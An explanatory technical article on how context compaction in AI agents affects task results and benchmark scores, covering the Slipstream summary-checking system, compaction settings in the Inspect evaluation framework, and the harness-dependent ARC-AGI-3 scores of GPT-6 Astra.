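Comparing the steps of two branches is less informative than comparing their results, because a small removal can change every later step. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) deleted parts of an agent's old reasoning on 80 tasks. Deleting a random 10% of the reasoning tokens reduced the agent's total input by 60.5%, while deleting 20% reduced it by 44.0% and deleting all of them reduced it by 63.6%. The paper calls this trajectory amplification. An early change affects which tools the agent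 uses, what it finds and when it stops. Some of the difference between the 10% and 20% results could also be due to chance.

### Why developers often can't run the test

Encryption prevents the most precise test of whether a removal changed the result. In *Governance Decay*, Chen isolated the effect of a missing rule by putting it back into a summary and leaving the rest unchanged. A developer can resend OpenAI's encrypted compaction item but can't edit it. Adding the rule in a later message would make it more prominent than it would be in the summary, and compacting the history again could lose different information.

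The model may also have changed since the failure, or the provider may have retired it. Lencevicius tested the game configurations on different days with Gemini 3.8 Flash, which has no dated version, so a change to the model could explain some of the differences. Alternating runs of the two branches today would be a fair comparison, but the results would apply to today's model.

Tools that affect the outside world cause another problem. An agent that has emailed a contract can't take it back for the second branch, and a web page may have changed since the original run. Wang and colleagues avoided this by using a mailbox they could restore for every continuation. Jarmak describes a safeguard for interrupted work that gives each external operation an identifier, so a retry doesn't repeat it. This prevents duplicate emails or payments, but a fair test still requires each branch to have its own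 copy of everything the agent can change.

Some histories are too long to run without any removal. According to Chai and colleagues, agent benchmarks already include histories of several million tokens, while Qwen3.6-27B has a window of 256,000. The developer could branch at the first compaction, when the history still fits, but this misses the effects of later compactions. The developer could also use a model with a larger window, but then the model changes as well as the history.

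A developer can also compare compaction with another way of shortening the prompt. KVMem, a system by Chai and colleagues, stores the model's intermediate results for old text and reloads the parts that seem relevant at each step. On a set of long coding tasks, Qwen3.8-27B succeeded on 48.4% with KVMem and 43.8% with compaction alone. This comparison doesn't show how the model would do with the full history in its prompt, because KVMem also leaves out most of a long history. Reliably detecting a difference of 4.6 percentage points would take about 1,800 unpaired runs per branch.

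### Checking a summary against the agent's next steps

*Slipstream*, the source of the earlier example in which a summary left out Tom, is also a system for catching such mistakes. It runs a short part of the branch without compaction while the agent is working. When the history reaches the trigger, a model starts writing a summary while the agent continues with the full history. The agent takes an average of 2.1 more steps in web searches and 3.7 in software repairs before the summary is ready.

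Those steps don't depend on the summary, so a judge model can check the summary against them. It checks whether the summary contains the facts and constraints the agent has just used, and whether it supports the same plan. In the example, the agent with the full history would keep checking Tom, so the judge could detect that the summary had dropped him. If the judge gives the summary at least seven out of ten, the agent switches to it and keeps its latest steps. Otherwise, the system first repairs the summary using the judge's explanation.

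Chen and colleagues compared this with ordinary compaction at three triggers for each combination of model and task:

| Agent's model | Task | Ordinary compaction | Slipstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Software repairs | 20.4–23.4% | 29.2–30.8% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Software repairs | 29.6–38.0% | 35.8–40.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Web searches | 52.7–55.3% | 57.3–58.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Web searches | 46.7–52.0% | 48.7–53.3% |

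Slipstream did better in all 12 comparisons, by 1.3 to 8.8 points, and finished 11.3 to 39.7% faster. The web-search gains are less certain, because those scores are all multiples of 1/150. That suggests the test had 150 questions, so the smallest gain may amount to only two more correct answers.

The improvement seems to come from the judge's check. When the researchers ran compaction in the background but accepted every summary, Qwen's accuracy on repairs stayed close to that of ordinary compaction. The judge rejected only 5.4 to 8.5% of summaries in repairs and 1.0 to 3.5% in searches, but one run can include several compactions, so the corrections could affect a larger share of runs. Even two small judges, with two and three billion parameters, raised accuracy on repairs by 4.8 to 9.8 points.

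Most errors that Chen and colleagues traced to compaction first appeared within a few steps. In searches, 97% appeared in the next step. In repairs, 60% appeared in the next step and 88% within three. A check that covers only the next few steps would miss errors that appear later.

Slipstream's judge is especially likely to miss a user's restriction. If the agent spends its next three steps copying records, none of those steps depends on the ban on deletion, so the judge is unlikely to check for it. Slipstream can therefore make an agent better at its task without making it more likely to obey the user's restrictions. The results also come from small models, and the repairs compacted at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, far below the 50,000-token minimum for Anthropic's threshold compaction.

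Developers could build a similar check around Anthropic's on-demand compaction, which can run in the background and returns a readable summary. But Slipstream's judge reads the agent's reasoning, and a judge here couldn't, because Anthropic encrypts it. With OpenAI's encrypted items, the judge couldn't read the summary either.

### Compaction settings in evaluations

Compaction can also affect published scores, because the software that runs an evaluation decides what stays in the model's prompt. The evaluation framework Inspect has five options, according to its compaction guide:

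| Option | What happens to the history | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Auto | The provider compacts it if it can, and otherwise a model summarises it | Tries the provider first |
| Native | The provider compacts it, or Inspect reports an error if the provider can't | No fallback |
| Summary | A model summarises it, but the system and input messages stay | The model under test writes the summary |
| Edit | Inspect clears old reasoning, then old tool results | Keeps reasoning from one turn and three tool results |
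| Trim | Inspect drops old messages, but the system and input messages stay | Keeps 80% of the conversation |

All five of Inspect's compaction methods start at 90% of the context window by default. Inspect recommends Auto for most purposes, but Auto can use different methods for different models. An evaluator comparing Claude 4.6 with an open model under Auto would use Anthropic's compaction for Claude and an ordinary summary for the open model, so the difference in their scores would partly reflect the compaction methods.

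Compaction can also start at an unexpected point. If Inspect can't determine a model's context window, it prints a warning and assumes 128,000 tokens, so compaction would start at 115,200 tokens even if the model could read a million.

A setting can also change meaning between versions of Inspect. Auto has a `memory` setting that controls whether Inspect warns the model to save important information before compaction. In a copy of the guide from February 2026, the default value turned the warning off for a provider's compaction and on for summaries. By May, the same value turned it on for both. Two evaluators could therefore run identical code with a provider's compaction, and only one of their models would get the warning, so a published score should be reported with the version of Inspect as well as the settings.

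Inspect keeps every message in the agent's history, including those compaction removes from the model's input. The guide doesn't describe a log entry for compaction, so an evaluator should check that the log also includes the input to each model call.

Inspect makes the branching test easier to approximate because compaction is a single setting. An evaluator can run the same tasks with and without it, provided the full histories fit in the model's context window. This compares whole runs rather than branches from one saved state, but it can show whether compaction affects the overall score.

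### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

How much context management can affect a score became widely known in September 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. The nonprofit ARC Prize tested the model on ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions. Players must work out the rules and the goal by acting, and a model scores higher the fewer actions it needs relative to humans.

ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses. Its Standard harness gives every provider's model the same simple interface, and the model decides which notes to carry forward. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the provider's own features for keeping reasoning and compacting the history. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results on games that aren't public, shown here with costs rounded to the nearest thousand dollars:

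| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Gap in points | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
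| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two best-known scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different levels of reasoning effort. At the same level, the gap between the two harnesses ranges from 35.9 to 80.5 points. The Provider Adapter runs were also cheaper at every level, and they used 49% fewer tokens across the combinations of game and effort level that both harnesses solved.

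Both harnesses remove old text, so these results don't compare removal with no removal. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that ARC Prize's original harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. The Provider Adapter keeps the reasoning and compacts old turns instead. Lencevicius points out that only the Standard harness includes an instruction inviting the model to write notes for later.

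ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3*, the set that ARC Prize uses for these scores has 55 games. If every game varied as much as Lencevicius's two runs that scored 58.17 and 18.11, the average over 55 games would have a standard error of about four points. The Provider Adapter also scored far higher at all six effort levels.

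The harness therefore clearly affected the result, but the scores don't show which part of it mattered most. In the bottom row of the table, the Provider Adapter still scored 61.5 points higher at the lowest setting. If that setting really turns reasoning off, there was little reasoning to keep, so compaction or the provider's message format could account for much of the gap.

In an earlier test, in July 2026, OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% by keeping the model's reasoning and turning on compaction. OpenAI reported only the combined effect of the two changes, so its results also don't show whether compaction by itself changed the score.

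Lencevicius tried to separate the effects by testing Gemini 3.8 Flash on four games and changing the harness in steps:

| Harness | Old turns | Invitation to take notes | Old reasoning sent back | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Dropped | Yes | No | 9.2 |
| Standard with summaries | Summarised | Yes | No | 63.1 |
| The same without the invitation | Summarised | No | No | 36.3 |
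| Provider Adapter | Summarised | No | Yes | 71.8 |

Replacing dropped turns with summaries closed 86% of the gap, even though the model never got its old reasoning back. The invitation to take notes also seemed to matter, because the score fell by 27 points without it. Sending back the reasoning then raised the score by 35.5 points.

These figures are uncertain because Lencevicius counted only one run per game and configuration, and chose games where the published gap was already large. In one game, the first two runs without the invitation ended early because the model's summaries came back empty. The second run scored 71.43. Lencevicius then gave the model more room to write summaries, and the third run scored 18.06. Counting the second run instead of the third would reduce the share of the gap due to the old reasoning from 57% to 35%. Gemini's results also may not apply to Astra.

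Reports of Astra's score often left out the harness. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score," and many reports compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledged that TNW's own launch coverage had made this mistake. The improvement in the Standard harness was still very large, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

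François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, had already commented on such comparisons after OpenAI's July test. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that he considered general API features acceptable if they weren't developed for the benchmark and were available to every customer. He conceded that different settings create "a potential parity issue," but accepted this as long as testers clearly report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both scores and labels the harness.

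Outsiders can't examine the cause of Astra's gap in much detail. ARC Prize publishes results for individual games in the public set, but only overall scores for the non-public set. Even ARC Prize can't read the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves. The harness also shortens long outputs and reasoning before uploading them, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness*, though the full responses remain in local recordings. But ARC Prize could test Astra without reading the reasoning, by changing one part of the harness at a time and repeating the runs, as Lencevicius did with Gemini.
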